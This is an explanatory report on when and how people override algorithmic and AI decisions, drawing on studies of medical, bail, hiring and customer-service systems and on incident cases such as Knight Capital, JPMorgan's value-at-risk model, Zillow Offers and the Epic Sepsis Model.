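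The assistant in that part of the study used Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak model. With GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, the same system answered 93% of a larger set of similar questions correctly. If physicians still corrected 34% of the system's wrong answers, they could reject fewer than 3% of its right ones before their overrides did more harm than good. Trials of AI in diagnosis suggest something similar. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors working with AI did better than doctors using conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

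Overrides still help where the AI is weak. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a system that recommends doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the doctors' decisions. That advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, and for those whose reasonable treatment options varied widely.

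The researchers then gave six complex written cases to 228 critical-care physicians. Those who saw a single recommended treatment made the best available choice in 56.3% of decisions, although the recommended treatment was the best one in only 31.8%. Many changed a poor recommendation to a similar but better treatment instead of rejecting it outright. A hospital that offered only "accept" and "reject" buttons could lose some of that benefit. The right to override clearly helped, but the value of the advice is less certain, because physicians without it made the best choice in 47.1% of decisions and the difference was not statistically significant.

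With AI agents, an override may mean taking over a task halfway through, so timing matters as well as judgment. In August 2024, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba randomly assigned some of its customer service workers to supervise an agent that answered routine inquiries. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that people had handled from the start.

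Customers rated the service on a five-point scale. When workers took over on their own initiative, ratings were 0.52 points lower than in chats that people had handled throughout. When monitoring software called workers in after detecting a frustrated customer, ratings were 0.93 points lower, and more customers came back with the same problem. By then the conversation had often been going badly for some time, and the workers put in less effort. When the software called workers in because a question exceeded the AI agent's abilities, ratings were not measurably lower, though the chats took 19% longer.

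Ratings were 0.86 points lower when the agent finished a chat alone than when a worker chose to take over. This gap may overstate the benefit of takeovers, because workers may have picked the chats that were easiest to rescue. Alibaba had no group of chats in which takeovers were forbidden, so its experiment can't show how allowing them affected ratings. Current agents are also much more capable than the one Alibaba tested.

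### The outcome nobody sees

After an override, an organization sees the result of the decision it made but not of the one it rejected. Banks face this problem with applicants they turn down, and courts with defendants they detain. A detained defendant can't miss a court date, so nobody knows whether the judge was right to overrule a recommendation to release.

Whether judges do worse than the tool can depend on how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which can't be observed. Angelova and colleagues calculated what they could have concluded without a way to estimate this behavior. The share of judges who did worse than the tool would be 98% if every detained defendant would have behaved well, because the tool could then have released any of them without harm, and zero if every one would have offended or missed court.

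The researchers narrowed this range by using the court's nearly random assignment of cases. Judges worked rotating shifts, so different judges saw similar mixes of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases showed how often such defendants misbehave when released. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against release rate and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. They repeated this for different risk scores to get the tool's expected misconduct rate at each judge's own release rate.

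Other researchers filled the gap in different ways, each with its own weakness.

| Study | What nobody could observe | How the researchers dealt with it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | What a store would have earned under the other decision | The retailer chose at random which stores followed the software | One retailer and one kind of decision |
| Angelova and colleagues | How detained defendants would have behaved | They extrapolated from judges who released nearly everyone | The estimate depends on the shape of the line |
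| Hoffman and colleagues | How long rejected applicants would have stayed | They compared exceptions with passed-over applicants whom the firm hired later | They did not see job offers, so some higher-rated applicants may have declined |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | What investigators would have found in cases that staff dropped | They recalculated the scores and checked the results of actual investigations | The corrected score is only a prediction |
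| Sivaraman and colleagues | How a patient would have fared under another treatment | Five experts rated every treatment option in advance | Experts can be wrong, and the cases were on paper |
| Chanda and colleagues | Nothing, because each question had a known answer | No estimate needed | Exam questions leave out what a doctor learns from meeting the patient |

The last weakness may make people look worse than they are at work, because a physician has no private information to add when everything relevant is in the question. The bail and hiring studies are more realistic in this respect, but most overrides in them were still poor.

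### Who should have the right, and for which cases

A company deciding who may override a model should first ask what information its staff have that the model lacks. The merchants knew about new products, and the hotline staff had heard the call. The case for a broad right to override is weak where staff have only the same data as the model and are less accurate than it is. Seniority is a poor substitute for this test. The judges who beat the bail tool had about as much experience as those who didn't, though they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

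Past performance is a natural basis for granting the right to override, but it is hard to measure for one person. If a loan officer makes 40 overrides in a year and 22 prove right, the success rate is 55% with a standard error of about 8 points, so the bank can't tell whether the officer does better than chance. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge and still found most individual estimates too imprecise to identify the good judges reliably.

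An organization can usually grant the right to override more easily by type of case, because it can pool many people's overrides. The retailer could have let merchants overrule the software on growing products and followed it on mature ones. A hospital could expect doctors to depart from treatment advice more often when a patient's signs conflict. It would need to choose the criterion carefully, since Sivaraman and colleagues found no comparable drop in advice quality for patients who were simply more severely ill.

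The right to override can also depend on which way staff want to change the decision. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to drop a case with a very high risk score, but not to investigate one with a low score. That makes sense if missing an abused child is much worse than an unnecessary visit. A bank may lose more by lending to someone the model would reject than by refusing someone it would accept, so it could require a second signature for those loans and let officers refuse loans on their own. It would then also have to watch for unfair refusals, which mainly harm the applicant.

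Asking staff to state what information they have that the model lacks could reduce careless overrides. The request should take seconds to answer, because a burdensome one would also discourage them from correcting real mistakes. Where errors do little harm and can be reversed, the organization can follow the model in a random sample of the cases that staff wanted to override, as the retailer did, and compare the results. This would be wrong for suspected child abuse or sepsis, so an expert panel would have to review past cases instead.

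An employer that relies on human review to stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR must let its reviewers change decisions, even if the software is more accurate on average. It can still give them the applicant's full file and tell them where the software tends to fail. It should also repeat the measurement whenever the provider supplies a new version, since the new model may be right in cases where staff have learned to distrust the old one.

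## Why do people with the right to override often not use it?

Reviewers with the right to change a model's outputs may almost never use it. Sometimes this is because the model makes few mistakes. In other workplaces, overriding the model takes extra time and can lose the reviewer a superior's goodwill or even a job, while accepting the output has none of these drawbacks.

Suppose a loan officer thinks a recommendation is wrong with probability p. Accepting a wrong recommendation brings the officer blame worth A, and overriding a right one brings blame worth D. Every override also takes effort worth c. The officer comes out ahead by overriding only if

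p > (c + D)/(A + D).

If a bank blames an officer equally for mistakenly overriding a model and mistakenly accepting its recommendation, and an override takes no effort, the officer overrides whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If the bank blames a mistaken override three times as heavily, and the officer minds the paperwork a fifth as much as the blame for a mistaken acceptance, the officer overrides only when the recommendation is more than 80% likely to be wrong. A bank that gains as much from correcting a wrong recommendation as it loses from overriding a right one would want overrides above 50%, so it misses the useful corrections between 50% and 80%. If the bank never blames anyone for following the model, an officer who considers only his or her own interests never overrides.

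In the formula, paperwork and approvals raise c, targets and discipline change A and D, and excessive trust in the model lowers p. Officers don't do this calculation, and some will override against their own interest because they care about the applicant.

### Written justifications in Polish job centers

The best-documented case of staff who could override a system but rarely did comes from Poland, where software sorted unemployed people into three categories. As Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software scored answers to 24 questions and filled in eight of those answers from existing records. It put about a third of people in the lowest category, which shut them out of most of the help that job centers offered, and nobody could appeal.

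An advisor could change the category but had to type a justification. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it recorded all such changes, and the ministry could inspect them. Advisors who accepted the result did not have to justify their decision.

According to ministry figures from 2015, advisors changed 0.58% of results. Almost half of them (49.3%) had made at least one change, but at that overall rate, an advisor with the average 2014 caseload of 234 unemployed people would change only one or two results. Later estimates of the share were higher but still below 4%.

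Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute advisors' reluctance to override partly to the written justification, which took time and could attract the ministry's attention. In 2015, 69% of the interviews took four minutes at most, or about 15 seconds for each question the advisor had to ask. A justification that took one minute to write would have lengthened a four-minute interview by a quarter. An advisor who has spent only four minutes with someone also has little basis for doubting the score. The European Data Protection Supervisor reported that some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides.

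Advisors accepted over 99% of the results, but probably not because they believed in them. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job-center staff called the tool useless in their everyday work. Some of them may have thought it accurate but pointless, since the centers had little help to offer. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that many clerks treated the computer's output as the final decision, although the designers had meant it as advice.

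Other advisors got around the software without overriding it. The questionnaire listed 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, but homelessness was not one of them. Some advisors picked the nearest answer, while others made sure a homeless person ended up in the lowest category whatever the scoring. HIIG describes clerks who adjusted the category to suit what the unemployed person expected. When staff can change the inputs, the official override rate understates how often they disagree, and nobody reviews these changes.

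Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the law behind the system in 2018, and the government stopped using it in 2019. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the system, found that policy, organization, professional norms and technology all shaped how well staff could oversee it. Earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human attention.

### Nurses who need a doctor's permission

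Some staff can override a model only with someone else's approval. In 2023, National Nurses United, an American union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* reports that 24% of them said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those nurses, 17% (about 43) said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% (about 85) said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor.

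A nurse who needs a superior's permission to override the system has to make the effort to ask, and the superior may refuse. If the superior approves half of the requests, regardless of their merits, each successful override takes twice as much effort on average. The nurse also has to disagree openly with the system in front of the superior, which is harder for someone new.

Scientific American describes a case in which a superior sided with the alert. A hospital's AI system had flagged an emergency patient for possible sepsis, and the protocol called for intravenous fluids. A nurse named Hart noticed that the patient had a dialysis catheter, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluids could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give them anyway because of the alert. Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises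 blood pressure without adding fluid. Hart had to disobey an instruction to protect the patient, and the physician became involved only by chance.

Hospitals have reason to require a doctor's approval before a nurse overrides an alert, because the nurse may be wrong and delayed treatment can kill a patient with sepsis. Requiring a second approval also doesn't always deter overrides. Child-abuse hotline staff in Allegheny County dropped many flagged cases even though they needed a supervisor's approval each time.

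It is unclear how many nurses work under such rules. National Nurses United surveyed 2,300 of its members in early 2024 and reported that 29% could not override the system when they disagreed with it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses call for pause on healthcare AI* applies the 29% only to nurses at facilities that use images and sounds to score pain and wounds. The union wants restrictions on hospital AI and surveyed people likely to share its concerns, so its surveys don't reliably show how many hospitals forbid nurses to override AI, though they are good evidence that some do.

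### Targets and discipline at UnitedHealth

UnitedHealthcare is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, the government-funded coverage that private insurers provide to older Americans. Its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020 for more than $1 billion. NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving the hospital.

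According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported in 2023, citing internal documents, that the company's managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. If the goal applied to each patient, a projection of 20 days would leave less than five hours of leeway. If it applied to an average, an employee who gave one patient three extra days would have to cut three days from other patients' stays. People recover at different speeds, so even a good forecast is likely to miss many individual stays by more than 1%.

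Families of two deceased patients sued in November 2023. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that they allege the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the projections, whether or not the patients needed more care. If this is true, D was very large and A was close to zero for these employees, and few would have risked an override for a patient they might never meet again.

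UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as a guide and bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. No court has decided which side's account is right. On February 13, 2025, a federal court in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. That ruling means only that the remaining allegations, if proved, could support a legal claim.

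In the latest significant ruling, on March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge fully or partly granted the plaintiffs' requests for internal documents in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth had opposed the requests in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The company must disclose records on whether it designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In May the court postponed the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. By August the two sides were arguing over a defense that UnitedHealth wanted to add more than a year after the deadline, which the plaintiffs opposed in *Plaintiffs'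 Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

### Automation bias

People may also accept a wrong output because they don't suspect it's wrong. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, distinguishes two forms of automation bias. A nurse who does nothing about a sick patient because no alert appeared makes an error of omission. If she follows a false alert despite evidence against it, she makes an error of commission. Green cites research showing that training reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. In one of Green's examples, London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were.

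The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues suggests that the bias doesn't depend on fear. Some physicians gave up correct answers after seeing the AI assistant's answers, although no manager had set them a target for agreeing with it.

The strength of the bias varies a great deal, however. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision-making, cites an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The review also cites several studies from 2025 that found frequent overrides of AI recommendations. The judges in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues overrode their tool far more often than the Polish job advisors did. Judges are presumably no less prone to automation bias than the advisors, but they have more independence and are not limited to four minutes per case. This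 suggests that working conditions explain much of the difference, though the tools and decisions also differed.

*From satisficing to artificing*, an interview study of front-line officials, similarly found that most combined the tool's advice with their own judgment, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. Such interviews may understate the tool's influence because, as Green points out, people often give an algorithm's advice more weight than they realize.

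### Green's case against relying on oversight

In a 2022 law journal article, Green argues that oversight requirements can make matters worse. Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. They follow bad advice from algorithms, and when they depart from the algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

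Green concludes from this that oversight requirements legitimize flawed systems. A government that would hesitate to let an inaccurate algorithm decide alone may adopt it if a person has the final say. Officials can then praise the algorithm's accuracy and, when critics point to its mistakes, answer that staff can override it. Austria's employment service called its algorithm objective and precise, but also described it as only a "second opinion" that needed human review.

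Green would require agencies to justify in writing their use of an algorithm for important decisions and to provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm. If officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

The human operator may also take the blame for an accident they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system and those who built it.

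Green applies the idea to the Detroit police, who arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated properly but considers the leaders and companies more responsible.

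Fear of this kind of blame could lead to more overrides. The Detroit officers got into trouble for following the machine. That penalty is A in the formula, and a larger A makes overriding more attractive. UnitedHealth employees allegedly got into trouble for departing from the machine's output. People are discouraged from overriding when the penalty for departing outweighs the penalty for following, and in daily work the penalty for departing may be more visible. A missed target appears in next month's report, while a wrongful arrest or a patient's death may never be traced to the person who accepted the output.

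### Whether better design can help

Defenders of oversight argue that people fail to override because of poor working conditions, which organizations can change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers know they may override, train on cases where the AI is known to be wrong, see the system's confidence and limits when they decide, and face no career penalty for overriding. It also recommends reviewing cases where overseers agree with the AI as well as cases where they disagree. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for language-model applications, treats effective oversight as partly dependent on whether the institution is willing to accept the consequences of an override.

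Green agrees that better design could help somewhat, but says how much is an open question. One promising measure is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. Green doubts that design can solve the whole problem, because organizations usually adopt an algorithm when it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it.

The two sides rely on different evidence. Green's evidence comes mostly from laboratory experiments and from simple scoring tools in courts, policing and welfare, and it predates the widespread use of generative AI. It is strong evidence that people often misjudge when to override, but weaker evidence about staff who have good information and enough time. The hotline workers in Allegheny County, whom Green mentions as an exception, caught many faulty scores.

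Supporters of better design have shown that oversight can work in particular places, but they have rarely tested their recommendations in real workplaces. *LAAF* notes that independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms have mostly used simulated conditions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that research on oversight consists largely of conceptual arguments and controlled studies of artificial tasks. Nobody appears to have removed the penalties for overriding in a workplace where staff rarely do it, then measured whether decisions improved.

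More overrides would not necessarily make decisions fairer. A large study by Gaudeul and others found that overseers followed a discriminatory AI's suggestions, but also overrode a fair AI to suit their own discriminatory preferences.

Green warned that any nominal human involvement might be enough to escape the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions, but in 2023, after Green wrote, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to accept Uber's largely symbolic review. Organizations can therefore rely less on a sham reviewer to avoid those restrictions, at least where someone can afford to take them to court.

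### What a low override rate can mean

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that when reviewers leave most outputs unchanged, the model may be strong or the review may be only a formality. The rate can also be high because staff are afraid to object. Suppose three banks each process 1,000 recommendations, and officers at each bank override ten, all correctly. The invented numbers below show how different the banks could be.

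| | Accurate model, attentive staff | Inattentive staff | Frightened staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong ones that officers notice | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong ones that officers override | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong ones that stand | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Planted errors overridden, out of 50 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Planted errors reported in confidence, out of 50 | 50 | 5 | 35 |

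Each bank has an override rate of 1%. A bank could also have an accurate model and inattentive staff, and it would do well until the model broke.

An organization can test whether staff correct mistakes by planting known errors. Airport security agencies similarly use software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. A bank could mix deliberately wrong recommendations into its officers' work and stop those recommendations before they affect an applicant. The errors have to resemble real ones, and officers must not know when the test is running. With 50 planted errors and a detection rate of 60%, the standard error is about seven percentage points, which is precise enough to judge a team.

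Planted errors don't show whether staff are inattentive or frightened, because neither group overrides them. To find out, the bank could also have someone outside the officers' chain of command ask them in confidence which recommendations they had doubted. It could also have officers record their own decision before they see the model's, a measure Green finds promising. If they initially disagree with the model in 12% of cases but override it in only 1%, they are usually abandoning their own decision when the two differ. The bank would still have to ask why, because they may have found the model persuasive.

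To test whether targets discourage staff from overriding a model, a bank could stop counting overrides against officers in some randomly chosen branches. If the override rate rose in those branches but not in the others, the target had been discouraging overrides. The bank would then need to check the additional overrides, since some of them may be mistakes. If the rate stayed the same, the more likely explanations would be that officers were not paying attention or that the model was accurate, although officers who remember colleagues being punished may need months to believe that the rule has changed.

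Review times are easy to collect. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend monitoring the average time per case and the detection rate for planted errors, but they report no trial of either. An officer who approves a 30-page application in eight seconds hasn't read it. A longer time is weaker evidence of a proper review, because a frightened officer may read the whole file, see the mistake and approve the loan anyway. It helps to check whether officers spend more time on difficult cases and whether they open the documents that the model did not use.

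The bank should also check what happened to the applicant and the officer after past overrides. *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, from People Managing People, quotes a software architect who says companies usually record the final outcome of an override but don't always record the disagreement itself. Without that record, a bank can't compare the later pay, ratings and promotions of officers who often overrode the model with those of officers who rarely did. If those who often overrode it fared worse even though they were mostly right, other officers have probably noticed.

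## What do incident investigations show about who could have stopped the system?

Records of overrides show how staff handle individual outputs. If a system makes errors faster than staff can correct them, somebody has to stop the system itself. Five well-documented cases, three failures and two successes, give some idea of who can do that. The cases can be compared by who saw the problem first, who had the authority to stop the system, who had the technical means, how long it took, and what the organization changed afterwards.

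### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. On August 1, 2012, a fault in its order router, a program called SMARS, cost it more than $460 million. The main official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

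SMARS was automated software that followed fixed rules and learned nothing from data, so nobody would call it AI today. The lesson about authority still applies to AI because a firm has to decide who may disconnect any automated system. The need may be greater with a trained model. Engineers can usually find a faulty line of code sooner than they can explain a model's strange outputs, so a team that insists on a diagnosis before stopping the system could leave a faulty model running longer than faulty code.

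When a customer ordered shares, SMARS split the order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges until it had filled the original. An old feature called Power Peg had once done this, using a counter to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if activated.

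In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS. A technician missed the eighth, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg, so on August 1, the seven updated servers handled customers' orders correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

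The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., when a Knight system began sending automatic e-mails to a group of staff. The 97 messages named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them as they came in. Nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30, or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held, among other things, trades Knight could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any control that could block orders. By the end of the incident, Knight held about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. If these had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit in about one second. The monitoring tool sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so the person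 watching had to know them. It also lagged on busy days, making its figures inaccurate.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS, its order router, when it behaved abnormally, and none to guide staff through a serious incident. Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. While trying to fix the fault, the team rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it was working. This made matters worse because those servers, like the eighth, still contained Power Peg, and new orders could now activate it on all eight.

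The technology staff evidently had the means to intervene, since they were changing the code on live servers, but the SEC did not identify anyone who had the right to disconnect SMARS. It concluded that these staff had needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without that guidance, an engineer would have had to decide alone whether to cut off a router that accounted for 1% or more of American share trading, and then explain the decision if the fault turned out to be trivial. Searching for the bug was therefore safer for the engineer, even though it was riskier for the firm.

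Knight already had automatic stops in one trading group, whose strategies shut themselves down when they exceeded limits on profit and loss. It also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used data from a weekend disaster drill to quote prices on Monday morning, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the controls on that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether its other systems might also send erroneous orders. The SEC criticized it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand" from recurring.

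Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and to hire an independent consultant (SEC, 2013). The consultant's review had to cover how Knight installed new code, whether firm-wide limits could block orders automatically, and how staff should respond to incidents. EU law now requires trading firms to have a kill function, which addresses the same weakness.

### The model that was supposed to restrain JPMorgan's traders

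JPMorgan Chase's trading losses in 2012, which came to at least $6.2 billion, involved a model that measured risk so that the bank could limit what its traders did. The Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, had built up very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders called the man behind these positions the London Whale.

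The office used a value-at-risk model, which estimates how much a portfolio could lose in a day under all but the worst conditions. The bank set limits on that estimate. A model that halves the estimated risk of every position lets traders hold twice as much under the same limit. In January 2012 the bank gave the office a new model that cut its measured risk by about half. To stop the system, someone would have had to refuse to approve the new model or put the old one back.

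The most detailed account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a bipartisan staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. According to *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a digest of that report on the investment site Insider Monkey, the analyst who developed the model worked for the traders instead of the risk managers and had never built such a model. He was "rushed" and "under a lot of pressure". None of this broke the bank's policy. The finished model contained untested components and required someone to upload key trading data by hand every day.

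The bank's own task force also published a report. According to a summary in the trade magazine CFO, an internal group that reviewed the model found that its calculations ran on spreadsheets and were "error prone". A risk committee approved the model anyway, and the bank never automated the calculations. The task force found that one formula divided by the sum of two rates when the modeler had meant to divide by their average. This halved the result, which made the market look calmer than it was.

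On paper, the bank had much of what American supervisors had asked for in SR 11-7 nine months earlier. People other than the developer had reviewed the model, and a committee had approved it. But effective challenge seems to have been missing. CFO's summary of the task force report mentions risk managers who did not consider themselves independent enough to challenge the office's practices, and a risk committee that seldom met. The office's chief risk officer, who had started in early 2012, was still learning the job while the traders built the positions.

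JPMorgan's London office breached its risk limits 330 times in the first four months of 2012, according to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*. The magazine reported that the bank responded by changing how it measured risk, with approval from as high as the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. In February, another risk measure projected that the bank could lose $6.3 billion on the trades. A key risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*. The people responsible for restraining the traders therefore saw evidence of the danger, but doubted either the evidence or their own authority to act on it.

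Senior managers in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office halted the trading in March 2012. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn’t Require Prior Disclosure* describes a letter in which the bank's finance chief told the SEC that the bank had reversed the model change by the time it filed its quarterly report in May. Neither step removed the positions the traders had already built. In July the bank conceded in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that the office's "judgment, execution and escalation" early that year "were poor". It later returned the office to its traditional work of balancing the bank's assets and liabilities.

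### Raised offers at Zillow

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. It set its offers using a pricing algorithm and the advice of pricing specialists. By early 2021 this business, Zillow Offers, had fallen behind its competitors. Zillow stopped buying homes that October and announced on November 2 that it would close the business. Shareholders sued over how far its staff had departed from the algorithm in the months before the announcement.

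The shareholders alleged that Zillow started a program called Project Ketchup to buy homes faster. Under it, purchasing managers allegedly added as much as 7% to the algorithm's price, according to a 2024 court order reprinted in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026). An earlier order from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), gives a slightly different version of the allegation, that Zillow raised its offers by an average of 4% to 8% across all its markets between about June and August 2021, to well above the figures of both the algorithm and the pricing analysts. Purchases more than doubled in a single quarter.

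Both orders recount the complaint, which relied partly on statements by former employees. For the 2022 ruling, the judge had to assume the factual claims were true, and no court later decided whether they were.

Zillow explained the closure differently. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said at the time that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices" had far exceeded what the company anticipated (Zillow Group, 2021). When Zillow paused purchases two weeks earlier, it had blamed a renovation backlog and shortages of labor and supplies. Zillow doesn't appear to dispute that its staff adjusted the algorithm's prices, because it argued in court that it first disclosed manual overlays in mid-November 2021. It described the adjustments as a way to improve the algorithm's accuracy in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

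That explanation is plausible up to a point. The 2022 order quotes Zillow's chief operating officer as saying the company aimed to keep its gain or loss on each home within about 2% and had earned almost 6% in the second quarter of 2021. On those figures, the algorithm had been offering too little, and an overlay that raised offers by about 4% would have brought the gain back to the top of the intended range. An 8% overlay would have produced a loss of about 2%, even if prices had kept rising as fast. Whether the overlays were a correction or a way to hit a purchasing target therefore depends largely on their size, which the lawsuit never established.

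Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter, and that the business lost about $304 million. According to the complaint, Zillow said it had overpaid for nearly 18,000 homes and might have to write down their value by up to $569 million, or about $32,000 each.

It isn't clear who first realized that the offers were too high. The pricing analysts were well placed to notice if managers regularly exceeded their figures, but nothing in the court orders suggests that the analysts could block an offer. On October 31, analysts at KeyBanc, an investment bank, reported that Zillow was listing many homes for less than it had paid. Only the executives could halt purchases across the company, and they had also announced a target of 5,000 homes a month. If the allegations are right, more than four months passed between the first overlays and the pause.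 An independent reviewer who compared results with and without the overlays, as British guidance for banks now recommends, might have raised the alarm sooner.

Zillow cut a quarter of its workforce when it closed the business. On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*). Three weeks later, the company agreed to pay shareholders $212.5 million in a settlement that still needs court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*).

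### Nurses' complaints at the University of Michigan

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital stopped the alerts from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. This was between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). Nurses noticed the problem first and reported that the model was producing far more alerts than they could handle.

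The hospital had a committee to make the decision. Its chair, Karandeep Singh, co-wrote a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine with Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They attribute the false alerts to dataset shift, which occurs when the data a model receives no longer resemble the data its developers used. Fever was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis before the pandemic, but became much less useful when many patients had fevers from a virus.

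Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. Two weeks after the first COVID-19 case, daily alerts were only 13% higher than in the week of that case. One week later they were 48% higher, although the hospitals had a third fewer patients. If Michigan followed this pattern, the committee acted within a week or two of when alerts began to climb. Nurses were well placed to give early warning because every extra alert gave them more work.

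The pause may not have been medically justified. The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy during the pandemic, and some of the additional alerts may have been correct, because the remaining patients were sicker than usual. They argue that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are stretched, and that hospitals had designed their response to the alerts for bacterial sepsis. The pause shows that a hospital can stop a model quickly, but it is weaker evidence that stopping the model helped patients.

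Nurses could not have noticed the model's other failing as easily as the excess alerts, because missing alerts are found only when somebody goes back through the records. According to a summary by NHLBI, the American government's heart and lung research institute, a study of Michigan's records from 2018 and 2019 found that the model had missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, while sending alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations. The model had therefore performed badly for some time before anyone paused it.

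Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee chose to "decommission" the model's use, which would make the decision a retirement, but Wong, Cao and colleagues call it a pause. Later evidence favors a pause. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, a University of Michigan news release about the alert study, Singh described the hospital's alert threshold in the present tense, so alerts had presumably resumed by then. The hospital does not appear to have published who restarted them, when, or on what evidence.

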